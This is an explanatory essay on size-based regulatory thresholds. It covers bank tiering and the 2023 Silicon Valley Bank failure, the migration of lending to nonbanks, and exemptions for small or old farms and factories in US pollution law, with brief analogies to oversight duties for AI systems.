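In June 2026, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, proposed raising the threshold at which a bank counts as large for its insurance fees from $10 billion to $30 billion and adjusting it every four years for inflation. Seay (2026) reports that 76 banks would change from large to small. The FDIC also proposed raising the threshold for resolution plans from $50 billion to $100 billion, according to Orrick (2026).

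By September the Fed was considering raising the top threshold from $700 billion to around $1 trillion, and the threshold for some requirements from $100 billion to around $150 billion, 证券时报 reports, citing the Reuters story. Some duties would keep their current thresholds, because only Congress can change the law that requires stress tests from $100 billion. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reports that on 1 December 2026 Bowman told Congress the Fed was still developing its proposal, which would update the thresholds every five years. Bowman said that some dollar cutoffs had not been updated in four decades and that small banks suffered most.

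Regularly indexing thresholds would remove one of the main complaints about them, but it wouldn't help when a bank grows much faster than the economy.

### A bank that tripled in two years

SVB served technology start-ups and their investors. Investors put a lot of money into start-ups in 2020 and 2021, and the start-ups deposited it at SVB. As a result, the assets of SVB's parent company rose from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. SVB invested much of the money in long-term bonds, mostly backed by mortgages, while interest rates were close to zero.

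The Fed began raising rates in March 2022. Existing bonds lose value when rates rise because new bonds pay more. A bond portfolio with a duration (a measure of how long the investor waits for the money) of six years loses about 6% of its value for each percentage point that rates rise. SVB had about $91 billion in bonds that it planned to hold to maturity, and by the end of 2022 they were worth about $15 billion less than their value in its accounts. The company's total equity was about $16 billion.

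Meanwhile, start-ups were raising less money and spending what they had. Over 90% of SVB's deposits were uninsured because they exceeded the FDIC's limit of $250,000 per depositor, so customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| End of 2017 | SVB's parent has $51 billion in assets. |
| May 2018 | Congress raises the $50 billion threshold. |
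| October 2019 | The Fed adopts the four categories. |
| 2021 | The parent's average assets pass $100 billion and it enters Category IV. |
| November 2021 | Supervisors issue six findings about its liquidity management. |
| May 2022 | Supervisors issue three findings about its board, risk management and internal audit. |
| August 2022 | Supervisors downgrade its governance. |
| November 2022 | Supervisors issue a formal finding on interest-rate risk. |
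| 8 March 2023 | SVB announces a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it has sold and a plan to raise capital. |
| 9 March 2023 | Customers withdraw more than $40 billion. |
| 10 March 2023 | California's banking regulator closes the bank. |
| 2024 | The Fed would have run its first stress test on the company. |

### What the supervisors saw

The Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own conduct seven weeks after the failure. Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision, led the staff who wrote it, none of whom had supervised SVB. They warn in the preface that they wrote with hindsight and in a hurry, and that more time might lead to different conclusions.

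The review blames SVB's managers and directors first, for failing to manage the bank's risks. In 2022 the bank failed its own liquidity stress tests and switched to less demanding ones. When its internal tests of interest-rate risk gave bad results, it assumed that deposits would stay longer, which made its exposure to rising rates look smaller. It also removed hedges that would have protected it.

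The review found that the Fed's supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew, and did too little about the problems they identified. They still gave SVB satisfactory ratings after the six liquidity findings in 2021. Examiners noticed weaknesses in how it handled interest-rate risk for several years before they issued the formal finding in November 2022. In August 2022 they began preparing an agreement that would have required SVB to fix its problems, but they had not delivered it when the bank failed. By then SVB had 31 open findings, about three times the average for similar banks.

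SVB's move into a higher tier may have slowed its supervision further. When its parent company approached $100 billion in assets, the Fed moved it from the team for regional banks to the team for large ones, which used a different rating system. The new team gave its first ratings in August 2022, about a year and a half later, and the company grew by tens of billions of dollars in the meantime.

Bowman returned to this point in October 2026, saying that supervisors knew of the major weaknesses at least nine months before the failure (EconoTimes, *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says*). If they did, a lack of information was not the main problem, and the extra reports that a stricter tier requires might have added little.

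### Would stricter rules have saved the bank?

The review's fourth finding, the disputed one, is that the 2019 categories and a less assertive approach to supervision made it harder to supervise SVB effectively. Without the changes of 2018 and 2019, the company would have faced the full liquidity coverage ratio, stricter capital rules and earlier stress tests.

Fed staff estimated that SVB would have fallen about 9% short of the full liquidity requirement in December 2022 and about 17% short in February 2023. To comply, it would have had to hold more cash or short-term bonds. The shortfall would also have given supervisors a clear number to act on. But FedFin (2023), a firm of policy analysts, points out that the ratio would not have looked dangerously low, because of how the rule treats uninsured deposits. The rule is also designed for a 30-day crisis. SVB lost about a quarter of its deposits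 in one day and expected to lose over $100 billion more the next, for a total of more than four-fifths. A bank that met the requirement exactly could not have paid out that much without emergency loans.

The older capital rules would have made SVB subtract from its capital the losses on bonds it was prepared to sell, about $1.9 billion at the end of 2022, but not the $15 billion loss on bonds it planned to keep. The deduction would have covered only about a ninth of the combined losses and left SVB's capital ratio lower but still comfortably above the minimum.

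Stress tests seem the least likely to have helped. The Fed's severe scenario for 2022 assumed a deep recession with falling interest rates, which raise the value of bonds, so SVB might well have passed.

The review concedes that stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure, though they would probably have made the bank more resilient. This seems right. Most other Category IV banks had the same light rules and survived, so the rules alone can't explain the collapse. The American Action Forum, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, blames inflation and the Fed's rate rises instead of the 2018 reform, but rates rose for every bank. SVB stood out for combining long-term bonds, uninsured deposits from one industry, and managers who altered their tests. The rules of a stricter tier would have discouraged the first two and might have exposed the third sooner.

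A letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026) argues that deregulation was a key contributor to the second, third and fourth largest bank failures in US history, all in the spring of 2023. Two of those banks, Signature and First Republic, fit this argument poorly because neither had a parent holding company. The stricter Dodd-Frank rules applied to holding companies, so most of those rules would not have covered the two banks before 2018 either.

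The argument about supervisors' attitudes is harder to test. Barr claimed that pressure to reduce burdens on banks made examiners slower to act and more inclined to collect more evidence first. In *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, bankregblog calls these conclusions the most interesting in the review but also the most "nebulous". They rest largely on interviews with staff, who had an obvious reason to say that policy had held them back. Still, a finding that stays open for months while a bank grows is consistent with the claim.

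The people judging the episode also have interests in it. Bowman, who voted for the 2019 rules, has since commissioned a new outside review from the consulting firm Starling Trust Sciences. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* gives the haste and limited scope of the first review as the reason for the new one. In June 2026 the Senate Banking Committee questioned the firm's ties to Randal Quarles, who designed the 2019 rules. The preliminary findings, published in September, assessed the conclusions of three earlier government reviews (Campbell 2026, *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*), so they do not yet settle anything.

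### A transition period that a fast-growing firm outruns

The clearest flaw in the tiers was their timing. SVB's parent entered Category IV in 2021, but because of three delays, the Fed would not have stress-tested it until 2024.

A company entered a category when its average assets over four quarters passed the threshold, so that one unusual quarter would not change its duties. Averaging makes little difference for a bank of stable size, but a company that triples in two years grows by about 15% a quarter, and its average reaches $100 billion when its actual assets are about $121 billion. The company then had a transition period before its first test. The Fed tested Category IV banks only in even-numbered years, so a company that became ready for testing in 2023 had to wait until 2024.

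How much this matters depends on growth. If a firm grows at a yearly rate *g* and the duty starts *T* years after it crosses the threshold, then

size when the duty starts = threshold × (1 + *g*)^*T*

If a duty starts three years after a bank reaches $100 billion in assets, a bank growing 5% a year will have $116 billion by then, and one growing 20% a year will have $173 billion. SVB grew about 73% a year in 2020 and 2021, which would have taken it to about $520 billion. Its growth stopped in 2022, so it was only a little over twice the threshold when it failed, before the stress test.

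The slow-growing bank also needs the delay least. At 5% a year, it takes more than four years to grow from $80 billion to the $100 billion threshold, which gives it time to hire people and build systems. A bank growing as fast as SVB gets there in about five months. It has the best excuse for being unprepared, but it is also the bank whose obligations supervisors should least want to delay.

The old $50 billion threshold would have worked better for Silicon Valley Bank, mostly by accident. The bank's parent was just passing that size when Congress raised the threshold in 2018. Under the old rules, it would probably have finished its transition around 2020 and been subject to stricter liquidity requirements before most of the new deposits arrived. This is a better argument against the 2018 law than any of the ratios, because it concerns what the bank would have built up over several years.

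KPMG's *Bank Regulatory Change* (2023) describes how, after the failure, the Biden administration urged regulators to restore the older rules for banks between $100 billion and $250 billion and to shorten the transition. The Fed's current plans move in the opposite direction. At SVB's rate of growth, raising the lower threshold from $100 billion to $150 billion would have delayed any duty tied to it by about nine months. Regulators could instead end the transition early for a firm that keeps growing, for example once it reaches one and a half times the threshold. Slow-growing banks would keep their full transition, while a bank like SVB would lose most of it within a year.

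## Lending that moved from banks to less regulated lenders

Thresholds sort banks into stricter and lighter tiers, but some lenders fall outside the tiers. Nonbanks, also called shadow banks, are lenders such as mortgage companies and investment funds that take no deposits. They can often make the same loans as banks without the capital rules, liquidity rules and stress tests that banks may face. Their share of US lending has grown greatly since the 1990s, and economists have used loan records to estimate how much of that growth is risk migration.

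### How the risk comes back

A stricter rule for banks can move a loan in four steps:

1. The rule makes the loan more expensive for a bank, for example by requiring the bank to fund more of it with shareholders' money, which costs more than deposits.
2. The bank stops making such loans or sells the ones it has, but borrowers still want the money.
3. A nonbank, which the rule does not cover, makes the loan or buys it.
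4. The nonbank has no deposits, so it borrows to fund the loan, often from banks.

Suppose a new rule makes a bank put $12 million of shareholders' money into a $100 million loan to a risky company, up from $8 million. If that money costs seven percentage points a year more than deposits, the extra $4 million costs the bank $280,000 a year, or 0.28% of the loan. An investment fund whose yearly costs used to be higher than the bank's by 0.2% of the loan can now offer the company a better rate. The fund puts in $20 million of its own and borrows the other $80 million from the bank.

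If the company then fails and repays only $70 million, the fund loses its $20 million and the bank loses $10 million. The bank loses less than the $30 million it would have lost by making the loan itself, but it still bears a third of the loss, through what its books show as a loan to a fund.

### Mortgages after the financial crisis

*Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2017) found that nonbanks made about 30% of new US mortgages in 2007 and 50% in 2015. Among loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a government agency that helps people with low credit scores buy homes, the nonbank share rose from about 45% to 75%. Some of the growth was a recovery, because many nonbanks had gone bankrupt or sold themselves to banks when investors stopped buying their riskier loans in 2007.

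Regulation and online lending both expanded in these years, and national totals can't separate their effects, so the researchers compared counties. For each county, they averaged the local banks' exposure to a particular regulatory pressure, giving more weight to banks that made more of the county's mortgages in 2008. If regulation was causing nonbanks to replace banks, nonbanks should have grown most where the local banks were most exposed.

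Nonbanks grew more in counties with more exposure to each of the four pressures the researchers tested. The table shows how much more nonbanks grew between 2008 and 2015 in a county with one standard deviation more exposure, which is a typical difference between counties.

| Pressure on local banks | Nonbanks' share of lending | Nonbank lending, relative to all lending in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding capital after the crisis | +3.4 points | +3.4 points |
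| Stricter capital treatment of mortgage servicing rights (the right to collect a loan's payments for a fee) | +1.9 points | +1.9 points |
| Lawsuit settlements over mortgages | +2.0 points | +6.5 points |
| Closure of a lenient regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision | +1.2 points | +5.2 points |

The average county saw rises of about 20 and 27 points, so no single pressure explains most of the shift. The timing is more persuasive than the size of the effects. Nonbanks' share jumped in the exposed counties in 2011, when the lenient regulator closed, and in 2013, when the rule on servicing rights became final. General economic trouble in a county would be unlikely to cause jumps in exactly those years.

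To divide the growth between regulation and technology, the researchers built a model in which borrowers choose a lender by its interest rate and the quality of its service. Regulation enters as a number, γ, that scales down a bank's chance of making a loan:

bank's actual market share = γ × the share it would have had without the added burden

They set γ to 1 in 2008 and calculated it for each later year. If the burden and the quality of online lending had both stayed at their 2008 levels, nonbanks would hardly have grown. Changing only the burden produces 12 of the 20 points of growth, and improving only online lending produces 6, which leaves about 2 points unexplained. The paper's main result is therefore that regulation explains roughly 60% of the growth and technology 30%.

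The 60% is less solid than the county comparisons because γ is inferred from the market share banks lost, not measured from any rule. It is the part of that loss that remains after the model accounts for interest rates, assuming that traditional nonbanks' service did not improve relative to that of banks. If banks had become less interested in mortgages after the crisis for reasons unrelated to regulation, γ would include that effect too.

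Nonbanks with ordinary loan officers charged interest rates only about 0.03 percentage points lower than banks did, and online lenders charged about 0.13 points more than banks. If nonbanks had gained business mainly by avoiding the cost of regulation, their rates should have been noticeably lower. Regulatory pressure seems instead to have led banks to turn down some borrowers altogether.

Bank rules can also help nonbanks indirectly. The liquidity coverage ratio, which most banks of SVB's size escaped, counts securities backed by FHA loans as easily sold assets. Banks therefore want more of these securities, which makes it cheaper for nonbanks to fund FHA loans. Buchak and colleagues cite evidence that the ratio raised nonbanks' share of FHA lending.

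The fourth step of the chain works differently for mortgages, because nonbanks sell almost every loan they make. By 2015 nearly 80% of online lenders' loans had some government guarantee, so taxpayers bore much of the risk. Among mortgages sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy home loans, people who borrowed from nonbanks were only about 0.02 percentage points more likely than bank borrowers to fall seriously behind within two years.

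### Banks' own mortgage companies

A loan can also escape the stricter rules without leaving the banking group. Before the crisis, many groups owned both a bank and a mortgage company, and regulators enforced the rules strictly on the bank and weakly on the mortgage company. An early version of *Mortgage companies and regulatory arbitrage* put mortgage companies' share of all US mortgages before the crisis at about 60%. That is roughly double the nonbank share that Buchak and colleagues report for 2007, probably because the 60% includes companies that banks owned.

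Demyanyk and Loutskina (2016) compared the loans that the two kinds of subsidiary made. The mortgage companies lent to people with lower credit scores and incomes and made larger loans relative to income, and their loans defaulted more often. Groups could use the mortgage companies to get around consumer protection rules, hold less capital and shield the parent from losses.

Some of these borrowers might have received the same loans from the bank if the group had owned no mortgage company, so the comparison alone doesn't show how many bad loans the gap caused. But Demyanyk and Loutskina conclude that the existing rules could have limited the decline in lending standards if regulators had enforced them on every type of lender. On this view, the main problem was uneven enforcement, which stricter rules for banks alone would have made worse.

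### Loans to companies

Large companies often borrow through syndicated loans, which several lenders share and can sell on. *The Rise of Shadow Banking* (Irani, Iyer and colleagues, 2021) tracks these shares from year to year, using US regulators' confidential register of who holds them. Nonbanks held about 20% of term loans, which are fixed sums borrowed for a fixed period, in 1993 and about 70% by 2014.

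The researchers used the register to compare banks that held shares of the same loan in the same year. Banks with less capital were more likely to sell, and this can't be due to the borrower's condition, since the borrower was the same. The link between low capital and selling was more than four times as strong for loans that examiners had marked as troubled, which require more capital.

A bank short of capital might have other problems that make it sell loans, so Irani and colleagues used a regulatory surprise to isolate the effect of the shortfall. In June 2012 US regulators proposed their version of Basel III, an international agreement on bank capital, and it was harsher than banks had expected on several points, notably mortgage servicing rights. This left some banks much further short of capital than others, for reasons that had little to do with their company loans. For each extra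 percentage point of shortfall, a bank was about 0.4 percentage points more likely to sell a given loan share in the next quarter, against an average of 2.5%.

Capital rules explain only part of the growth, however. When banks' capital ratios were one standard deviation (2.1 percentage points) lower, nonbanks' share of a loan was 3.25 points higher. Even several changes of that size would fall far short of a rise from 20% to 70%.

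Nonbanks' arrival also made credit less reliable in the 2008 crisis, but only where their own funding was fragile. Loans that had relied on hedge funds, broker-dealers and similar investors, which can lose their funding quickly, were less likely to survive to the end of 2008. An extra ten percentage points of funding from these investors was associated with a 4-point rise in the share of loans that disappeared from the register, compared with an average of 66%. Loans that had relied on insurers and pension funds, whose money is more stable, showed no such effect. Lenders were not assigned to loans at random, so riskier loans might have attracted the fragile funds, though the borrowers' finances and later performance showed no sign of this.

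### The 2013 guidance on risky loans

In March 2013 the Fed and two other US regulators issued guidance to discourage banks from making leveraged loans, which are loans to companies that already have a lot of debt or otherwise seem risky. The guidance covered every supervised institution in this business. In November 2014 the regulators clarified that it also applied to banking groups' nonbank subsidiaries, so groups could not avoid it by lending through those subsidiaries, as they had with mortgages.

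New York Fed economists Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018) found in *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk* that the leveraged lending guidance mainly affected large, closely supervised banks, and only after regulators had clarified it. This lending then moved to nonbanks outside the banking groups. So the guidance moved more business once it was specific and supervisors enforced it.

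The economists found no evidence that nonbanks had laxer lending standards than banks, which weakens the usual worry about lending moving to nonbanks. But the nonbanks also borrowed more from banks after the guidance. The economists wrote in an earlier summary, Liberty Street Economics' *Did the Supervisory Guidance on Leveraged Lending Work?* (2016), that the cut in banks' lending therefore did not necessarily reduce risk by the same amount. The increased borrowing is the best evidence for the fourth step of the chain, but it is incomplete. The nonbanks only "possibly" used the money for leveraged loans, according to the economists, and the figures don't show how much of the risk returned to banks.

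### Borrowers whom banks had left

The move to nonbanks also helped some people. Buchak and colleagues found that nonbanks had a larger share of lending in counties with more Black and Hispanic residents and higher unemployment, and that nonbanks' borrowers earned about $9,000 a year less than banks' borrowers in 2015. Lawsuits had targeted banks over their treatment of poorer and minority borrowers, and banks seem to have responded partly by lending less to these borrowers. Nonbanks increased both their lending and their market share in the counties whose banks had paid the largest settlements, so they replaced at least some of the loans that banks no longer made.

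If regulators had stopped nonbanks from growing without changing the pressure on banks, some of these borrowers would probably have had no mortgage. For this reason, Buchak and colleagues do not call the shift harmful. They note that the failure of nonbanks might threaten the banking system less because nonbanks don't rely on insured deposits, but that nonbanks also depend heavily on government guarantees.

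Regulators worry that nonbanks may run out of cash when many borrowers stop paying at once. By the start of the pandemic in 2020, nonbanks were servicing about half of US mortgage debt. A servicer collects the monthly payments and often has to pay investors even when borrowers miss theirs. Nonbanks hold more capital than banks on average, but they have no deposits to draw on.

### When an activity will move

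Some lending stayed with banks despite the same rules, and the exceptions help to show what migration requires.

Lending can move out of banks only if other lenders can supply it. A credit line lets a company borrow at any time up to a limit, so the lender must always be able to find cash, which is easier for a bank with deposits. When banks sold shares of credit lines, about 92% went to other banks, whereas about two-thirds of term loan shares went to nonbanks. Irani and colleagues also found that weakly capitalised banks were no more likely than others to sell credit lines. *Beyond the Balance Sheet Model of Banking* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2018) likewise describes limits to how far nonbanks can replace banks in mortgages.

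For lending to move, customers must also not care much who serves them. Banks and less regulated lenders offer homeowners nearly the same mortgage at nearly the same rate. Small companies are harder for an outsider to assess. When banks sold shares of term loans, other banks bought almost half of the smaller shares but only about a fifth of the larger ones.

Finally, the gap in duties has to be wide enough to pay for the move:

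saving from the lighter duty > extra cost of using the other supplier

Tenant screening easily meets the first two conditions, because many firms can run the same software and applicants don't choose who scores them. The third depends on whether the cost of the duty grows with the number of applications. A bank's capital cost rises with every loan, so the largest banks had the most to gain from selling. If oversight of an AI system costs a flat €10,000 a year, a landlord with a thousand staff would gain almost nothing by handing its screening to an exempt agency. If the duty instead requires someone to spend five minutes on each of 100,000 applications a year, it takes more than 8,000 hours, or about five full-time employees, and the landlord has a good reason to look for an exempt agency.

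## Size and age exemptions in US pollution rules for farms and factories

Since the 1970s, US pollution law has set lighter duties for small farms and factories, and for factories built before the rules. Pollution is easier to measure than the harm prevented by lending rules, which loan records seldom show. A monitor in a river detects ammonia whether or not the farm upstream is exempt.

### How many pigs make a large farm

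The Clean Water Act requires a permit to discharge pollution into rivers and lakes from an identifiable source such as a pipe. Most farms don't need one because rain washes pollution off their fields instead of it coming from such a source. The main exception is farms that confine many animals in barns or pens and must dispose of their manure. The table gives some of the size classes in the federal rule, eCFR's *Concentrated animal feeding operations*.

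| Animals | Medium farm | Large farm |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs of 55 pounds or more | 750 to 2,499 | 2,500 or more |
| Dairy cows | 200 to 699 | 700 or more |
| Other cattle | 300 to 999 | 1,000 or more |
| Meat chickens, dry manure | 37,500 to 124,999 | 125,000 or more |
| Meat chickens, liquid manure | 9,000 to 29,999 | 30,000 or more |

The rule covers large farms automatically. It covers a medium farm if waste reaches a river or lake through a man-made ditch or pipe, or if a stream runs through the farm and touches the animals or their waste. Officials can apply the rule to a smaller farm only after inspecting it, finding the same kind of direct discharge and judging it a significant polluter.

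These thresholds follow the weight of the animals. Regulators count in "animal units" of 1,000 pounds of live weight, equal to one beef cow, about 2.5 hogs or 125 chickens, according to Investigate Midwest's *Researchers identify thousands more Iowa livestock facilities than state database shows* (2026). So 1,000 cattle, 2,500 pigs and 125,000 chickens each equal 1,000 units. Live weight tracks the amount of manure much better than a count of workers would. Chicken farms that handle manure as a liquid enter the large class at about a quarter of the usual number of birds, presumably because liquid spills and leaks more easily.

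The rule also limits owners' ability to avoid the threshold by splitting a farm. Two farms with the same owner count as one if they adjoin or share a waste disposal system. A 4,800-pig farm divided by a fence therefore still counts as one farm, but two 2,400-pig farms a few miles apart, each with its own waste system, count separately.

In 2003 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made its rules for large farms much more burdensome, requiring every large farm to apply for a permit and spread its manure no faster than crops could absorb it. Many pig farms had more manure than their land could take, so they would have to rent fields or truck the manure away. Farm groups and environmental groups both sued, and in 2008 the EPA dropped the requirement that every large farm apply but tightened the manure rules.

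### Pig farms just below 2,500

*Effects of Size-Based Environmental Regulations* (Sneeringer and Key, 2011) tested whether farms adjusted their size to escape these duties. It looked for a sudden break in the number of farms at the threshold, much as Dharmapala did for listed companies.

*Stricter Rules Prompt Livestock Producers To Choose Farm Size* (2012), a summary for the US Department of Agriculture, describes the test. It used the national farm censuses of 2002 and 2007, before and after the stricter rules, and covered only farms that raise pigs to market weight. The 2,500-pig threshold was the same in both years, so a new break at that size would point to the new duties as the cause.

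In 2002 the number of farms changed smoothly across the size threshold, but by 2007 it broke sharply there. Sneeringer and Key estimate that 8% of the farms near the threshold that might have faced the rules avoided them by staying just below it. In some states the share was as high as 23%.

Pig farms were generally growing over these years, so fewer had under 1,700 pigs and more had over 3,500. That trend doesn't easily explain a cluster of farms just under 2,500. By staying that size, these farms also gave up the lower production costs of larger farms.

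Chen and Lade's *Environmental Regulation of Hog Feeding Operations* shows a sharp spike in the number of farms just under 2,500 pigs in Iowa, the largest pig-producing state. These farms must still have a manure plan, which Iowa requires from about 1,250 pigs. The spike suggests that the further federal duties were costly enough to avoid even for farms that already had some paperwork.

Nene (2013) studied the ten states that produce the most pigs and found that stricter environmental rules had little effect on small farms but reduced the number of large ones.

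### What happened in the rivers

The EPA expected the 2003 rules to improve rivers enough to justify their cost. Chen, Lade and colleagues (2025), in *Size-based regulation and water quality*, checked this in Iowa by linking state records of pig farms to pollution monitors downstream. Their data cover 2000 to 2012, and ammonia downstream of large farms fell by 6% to 8%, according to Ohio State University's *Study Uncovers the Impact of Clean Water Act Regulations on Water Quality* (2025). Most of the improvement came in months of heavy rain, when manure is most likely to spill or wash off fields. The researchers found little or no improvement in phosphorus or dissolved oxygen.

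However, pollution rose downstream of the exempt mid-sized farms. These farms had increased in number faster than large ones, so Chen and colleagues estimate that the rule had little discernible effect on Iowa's water as a whole.

Growth in an exempt class can easily cancel such a gain. Suppose a state has 100 large farms that pollute equally, and a rule cuts their pollution by 7%, or the equivalent of seven large farms. If an exempt mid-sized farm pollutes half as much as a large one, 14 new mid-sized farms would cancel that reduction.

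Iowa's pig industry was already expanding, so some of the mid-sized farms would probably have opened without the rule. But the researchers think the rule encouraged many to enter below the threshold, and the cluster of farms just under 2,500 supports that view. Pig farming grew in the class with lighter duties, much as lending moved to nonbanks. Unlike the shift in lending, this growth needed no outside supplier, because a farmer planning a new barn can choose its size.

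Farms outside the rules are also harder to count. Investigate Midwest reports that in 2026 researchers found thousands more livestock facilities in Iowa than the state's database contains. The researchers counted farms too small for state regulation because, they argued, these farms also add to the manure that can reach rivers.

### Fewer new factories in dirty counties

The Clean Air Act treats factories differently depending on where they are. Every year since 1978, the federal government has decided which counties meet its air quality standards. In a county that fails, existing plants must install controls that are "reasonably available". A new or expanding plant must meet a much stricter emission limit, go through a long review before construction, and offset each ton of pollution it will add with a cut elsewhere. Larger plants face stricter requirements, and regulators put more effort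 into enforcing them.

Counties fail and meet air quality standards at different times, so economists can compare the plants that open under each condition. *Effects of air quality regulations on polluting industries* (Becker and Henderson, *Journal of Political Economy*, 2000) found that failing the standards reduced the number of new plants in polluting industries by 26% to 45%. The reduction was largest in industries with bigger plants. Production shifted towards firms that own a single plant, which regulators watched less closely.

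A fall in plant openings in dirty counties relative to clean ones does not necessarily mean that fewer plants open nationwide. Suppose the two groups of counties would each have gained 100 plants, but the rules lead 15 owners to build in a clean county instead of a dirty one. The dirty counties then gain 85 plants and the clean ones 115. That is 26% fewer in the dirty counties, the low end of the estimate, but the country still gains 200 plants. Such a shift may still be worthwhile if it moves pollution away from places where the air is already bad.

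The effect on the size of each new plant is less certain. In an earlier version of the paper, *Effects of Air Quality Regulations on Decisions of Firms in Polluting Industries*, Becker and Henderson found that regulation made new plants in failing counties start 50% to 100% larger than those elsewhere, while plants more than ten years old showed no difference. A firm that faces a long review every time it expands has good reason to build at full size straight away. In the published article, they put more weight on the move towards small plants, which they say made pollution worse.

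### The claim that small firms pay more per worker

In the United States, the most quoted evidence that small firms pay more per worker to comply is a series of estimates that began in the 1990s for the Office of Advocacy, which represents small firms inside the federal government. In *The Impact of Regulatory Costs on Small Firms*, Crain and Crain (2010) estimated that federal rules cost $10,585 per employee each year in firms with fewer than 20 employees and $7,755 in firms with 500 or more. Their figures for environmental rules account for the gap.

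| Employees | Environmental rules, per employee | All other federal rules, per employee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | $4,101 | $6,484 | $10,585 |
| 20 to 499 | $1,294 | $6,160 | $7,454 |
| 500 or more | $883 | $6,872 | $7,755 |

Without the environmental costs, the smallest firms would pay slightly less per employee than the largest. The claim that regulation as a whole costs small firms more per employee therefore depends on the environmental estimate.

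The same is true of the newer figures. Crain and Crain (2023), in a study for the National Association of Manufacturers, estimated that rules cost small manufacturers $50,100 per employee and large ones $24,800. In the breakdown of these totals that Crews (2026) reprints in *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026*, environmental rules cost $40,700 per employee at manufacturers with fewer than 50 staff and $12,500 at those with more than 100. All other rules cost $9,400 per employee at the small manufacturers and $12,300 at the large ones. The $50,100 figure is still in official use, for example in the SBA Office of Advocacy's *The Voice of Manufacturing* (2025).

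For the 2010 estimate, Crain and Crain worked out the effect of size from 208 averages, each covering one manufacturing industry in one state in 1992. They estimated how spending on pollution control per employee varied with the average firm's workforce and sales:

% change in cost per employee = −0.431 × (% change in employees) + 0.698 × (% change in sales)

The −0.431 describes how the cost per employee changes when a firm hires more people while its sales stay the same. The published conclusion treats it as the measure of how much cheaper compliance becomes with size, but firms that grow usually sell more too. If employees and sales both rise by 1%, the cost per employee rises by 0.698 − 0.431, or about 0.27%. By this equation, a firm that doubled both would pay about 20% more per employee, which is the opposite of the published conclusion.

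The economist Winston Harrington made much the same objection to an earlier estimate in the series, calling its claim about economies of scale "utterly without foundation" (quoted in Becker, Pasurka and Shadbegian 2013, *Do Environmental Regulations Disproportionately Affect Small Businesses*).

In 2011 the Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of an Estimate of the Total Costs of Federal Regulations* criticized Crain and Crain's estimate of the total cost of environmental rules, $281 billion a year. Crain and Crain had added figures from academic studies, some based on data more than 30 years old, to forecasts that agencies made before their rules took effect. Some of the periods overlapped, so they may have counted some costs twice. They also used only the top of their sources' range of $175 billion to $280 billion. They replied that estimates were missing for some important rules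 and that agencies tend to understate costs, though the White House budget office has found little evidence that agencies do.

If the total is too high, the cost per employee is too high by the same proportion for small and large firms. The ratio between them stays at almost five to one, so the case against that ratio rests on the equation and on better data.

### What the plant surveys found

Becker, Pasurka and Shadbegian had better data. For most years from 1974 to 1994, and again in 1999 and 2005, the Census Bureau asked manufacturing plants what they spent on controlling air pollution, water pollution and solid waste. The economists matched the answers to each plant's workforce and output, which gave them 321,526 yearly reports, and compared plants of different sizes, adjusting for industry, state and year.

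Among plants with fewer than 50 employees, 51% reported spending nothing, compared with 5% of those with 1,000 or more. Some of these plants may have had no costs, while others may have left the question unanswered or answered it wrongly. The economists therefore ran the analysis under both assumptions and argue that the truth lies in between. They also left out 628 reports with implausibly high spending.

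| How much more plants with 1,000 or more employees spent than plants with fewer than 50 | If the zeros are real | If the zeros hide real spending |
|---|---|---|
| Per $1,000 of output | $1.92 | $5.49 |
| Per $1,000 of output, also allowing for the plant's age and whether its owner has other plants | $1.34 | $4.41 |
| Per employee, in 1979 dollars | $225 | $959 |

Large plants spent more under either assumption, and they spent more per employee, so the choice of measure doesn't explain the disagreement with Crain and Crain. Both sides had possible biases. Two of the three economists worked for the EPA, which wrote many of the rules, while Crain and Crain worked for an office and an industry group that campaign against regulatory costs. The survey evidence is still much stronger, because it compares individual plants and spans three decades, but it covers only manufacturing, not shops or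 farms.

### How exemptions can hide a fixed cost

Becker and colleagues don't dispute that fixed compliance costs should make pollution control more expensive for small plants, but they argue that two other factors outweigh this effect. Small firms face lighter rules, which also distorted the comparison across all American establishments. Inspectors concentrate on large plants, so a small plant can sometimes operate without pollution controls at little risk.

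Suppose, as a made-up example, that half of all small plants are exempt or never inspected and spend nothing, while the other half spend $8 per $1,000 of output. Among large plants, 95% spend $6 per $1,000 and the rest spend nothing. Small plants then spend less on average than large ones, $4 against $5.70, even though a small plant that has to comply spends a third more than a large one.

The surveys show signs of this pattern. When the economists treated the zeros as real and looked only at plants that spent something, spending relative to output no longer rose steadily with plant size. It fell with size in one of their two preferred versions, and fell and then rose in the other.

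The result therefore undermines the claim that existing small firms pay several times as much as large ones, but it doesn't show that they could easily afford the full duty, because it measures what they paid with the exemptions in place. It also misses any small plant that never opened because of the cost. An older study by Pashigian, which Becker and colleagues describe, found that environmental rules in the 1970s left industries with fewer and larger plants, as one would expect if small plants struggled to survive. But the study compared whole industries, so other changes in them could have had the same effect.

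### Keeping the old plant

Grandfathering gives the owner of an old plant a reason not to replace it. Suppose a new boiler would save a factory $5 million a year in fuel and cost $4 million a year to finance. The owner would buy it. But if the new boiler must also have pollution controls that cost $3 million a year, while the old one is exempt, the new boiler's total cost rises to $7 million a year and the owner keeps the old one.

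This can leave the air dirtier than having no rule. If the old boiler emits 10,000 tons a year, a new one without controls 6,000 and a new one with controls 1,000, the factory emits 6,000 tons with no rule. It emits 10,000 under a rule that covers only new boilers, because the owner keeps the old one. If the old boiler needed the same $3 million controls, the owner would pay for them either way and would buy the new boiler, cutting emissions to 1,000 tons.

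Under the Clean Air Act, an older plant usually loses its exemption when its owner significantly expands or modernises it. The EU uses a similar trigger for AI systems already in use. Owners can avoid the Clean Air Act trigger by patching old equipment, which keeps the plant running but does little to reduce its pollution.

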